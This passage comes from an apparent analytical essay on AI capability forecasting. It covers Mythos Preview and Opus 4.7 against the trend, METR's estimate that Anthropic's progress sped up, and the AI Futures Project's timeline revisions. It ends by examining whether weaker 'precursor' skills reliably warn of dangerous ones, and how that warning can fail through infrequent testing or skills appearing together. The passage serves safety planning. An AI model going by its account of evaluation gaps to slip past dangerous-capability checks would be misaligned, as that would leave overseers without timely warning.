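A result above the trend improves later forecasts only if at least some of the lead lasts. Mythos Preview's lead seemed not to last. Nine days after announcing that model, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the earlier trend according to the company's own capability index. A forecaster who had moved the whole trend line up by six months would have expected too much of Opus 4.7.

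Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that progress had slowed. Anthropic announced it and Mythos Preview so close together that it had little time to apply what it had learned from one model to the other. Mythos Preview was also reportedly in a larger class than the Opus models. Releasing a less capable model did not lower the best available score, so a line through record scores would have stayed above the old trend.

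In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters treated Mythos Preview's lead over the long-term trend as partly temporary. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) started from surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI sped up their coding. The estimates rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed from AI (the estimate minus 1) doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this doubling time to three and a half months to account for Mythos Preview's lead. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

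By November there was more evidence that the pace had changed. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's research with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

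The total gain over a year can't easily distinguish faster growth from a single jump.

| What happened from October 2025 to October 2026 | Months ahead of the old trend at the end |
|---|---|
| One jump in April, otherwise the old pace | 6 to 7 |
| Growth 1.4 times as fast | about 5 |
| Growth 1.9 times as fast | about 11 |

The lower end of METR's interval, 1.5, also gives a lead of six months. The timing of the gains distinguishes a single jump from faster growth, because the lead stays the same after a jump but keeps increasing with faster growth. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos Preview, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Including recent models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

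If that is right, forecasters who used only public scores lacked the data that mattered most. Outsiders can't fully check this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Lewis's objection to the units also applies here: if a point on the capability scale represents a larger improvement at one level than at another, steady progress could look like acceleration. The evidence for a lasting speedup is fairly strong for Anthropic's own models but weaker for the whole industry.

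### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how forecasters revised their timelines in response to new results. The project's main milestone at the time was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

| Median estimate | Before | After |
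|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of METR's horizon, Kokotajlo | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Doubling time of METR's horizon, Lifland | 5.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 80% horizon needed for the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | 3 years | 1 year |
| Arrival of the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Arrival of the Automated Coder, Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

Their medians for AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive work also moved about a year and a half closer.

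By a rough calculation, the faster doubling rate accounts for about three-quarters of Kokotajlo's revision, and the lower horizon requirement accounts for the rest. The calculation assumes a working year of 2,000 hours, starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and keeps the doubling time constant. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes 12.3 doublings, or 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Reducing the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or another six months. The project's own model is more complicated and lets progress accelerate, so these figures explain the direction of the revision but not its exact size.

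New models were only part of the reason for the faster slope. The project added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and found that they continued the fast trend seen since 2024. It also cited its own further analysis of old results and METR's switch to version 1.1, which had made the trend steeper for existing models. Evidence other than evaluations also contributed, including Claude Code's annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion. The revision therefore can't show how much forecasters gained from the new scores alone.

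Kokotajlo's lower requirement depended on a judgement about what Opus 4.6 could do in practice, since no formula links METR's horizon to replacing programmers. By August, Lifland and colleagues considered this a huge weakness of forecasts based on time horizons. They were unsure which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. They preferred to forecast from the speed-up that AI gives programmers:

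months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 times, a required speed-up of 20 times and a doubling time of five months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Speed-up is a measure closer to the outcome than a test score is, but its starting value is much less certain. In an earlier study, METR had estimated a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it thought was biased downwards, while Anthropic's staff had reported 4 times. Horizons, speed-ups and revenue all gave similar dates, and the August forecasts moved only slightly.

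METR's November report had a far larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from it that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their model had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They named the METR report as the biggest cause of the change.

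Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require research labour to speed up about 10 times. Capability depends on computing power as well as algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. The guess of 10 also allows for progress getting harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, but they may be too optimistic, and each step of the estimate relies on simple assumptions.

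Mowshowitz found the result less surprising because six weeks earlier Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. For forecasters who had discounted the company's claims, METR's report mattered partly because it came from an outside organisation. METR also investigated how a company does research, using interviews and internal data as well as scores. The largest revision therefore came from evidence about the causes and effects of progress, which capability test scores rarely provide.

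### Whether weaker skills appear first

Developers' safety plans rely on the forecast that, before a model becomes dangerous, it will show weaker "precursor" skills that evaluators can detect in time. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks this forecast into several assumptions. The weaker skill must be necessary for the dangerous one, evaluators must manage to elicit it, and the gap between the two must be large enough to allow a response.

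Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody understands how skills develop well enough to assume, in general, that a model will learn one skill before another. They accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But in other cases, a model might reach a dangerous result without the skill that evaluators chose to test.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the warning can fail even if the order is right. Evaluators may test too rarely and miss the period between the weaker skill and the dangerous one. Or both skills may appear together, perhaps because a single underlying improvement produced them.

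The trend line shows how much warning time developers lose when progress speeds up. Suppose a dangerous skill requires a time horizon two doublings longer than the warning skill does. At a seven-month doubling time, developers have 14 months to respond, and at four months they have eight. If they test every six months and the warning skill appears just after a test, they lose almost six of those months, leaving about eight in the slow case and two in the fast one. In the fast case, a measurement error of one doubling, or four months, could use up the remaining two.

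If general capability, the common factor behind most scores, determines success on both tasks, models should pass the easier one first, which supports the assumption. But a jump in general capability can take a model past both thresholds between two releases, which weakens it. Mythos Preview made about six months of normal progress in two months, so a gap of less than six months' normal progress could have disappeared within a single release.

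In cyber testing, Opus 4.6 got halfway through AISI's simulated attack on a company network before any model completed it, so its partial success was a warning. On the harder Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures gave no indication that GPT-6 Astra would succeed two months later. Easier tests had shown that GPT-5.6 Sol had considerable cyber skill, but not how soon a model would succeed on the harder range.

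In biology, models matched experts on a written test before the laboratory trial found any clear benefit to beginners on its main measure. This fits the assumed order, but it also shows that a warning can come well before the practical ability it is meant to predict. A developer that acts on every such warning will sometimes impose restrictions early, but waiting for practical proof may leave it no time to act.

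Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting capabilities accurately. Forecasters now have a short record, and it is poor on dangerous skills. They underestimated results on Cybench and the virology test and overestimated them in the laboratory trial. None of them used a measured warning skill to predict when a particular dangerous skill would follow, so the kind of forecast the safety plans depend on remains largely untested.
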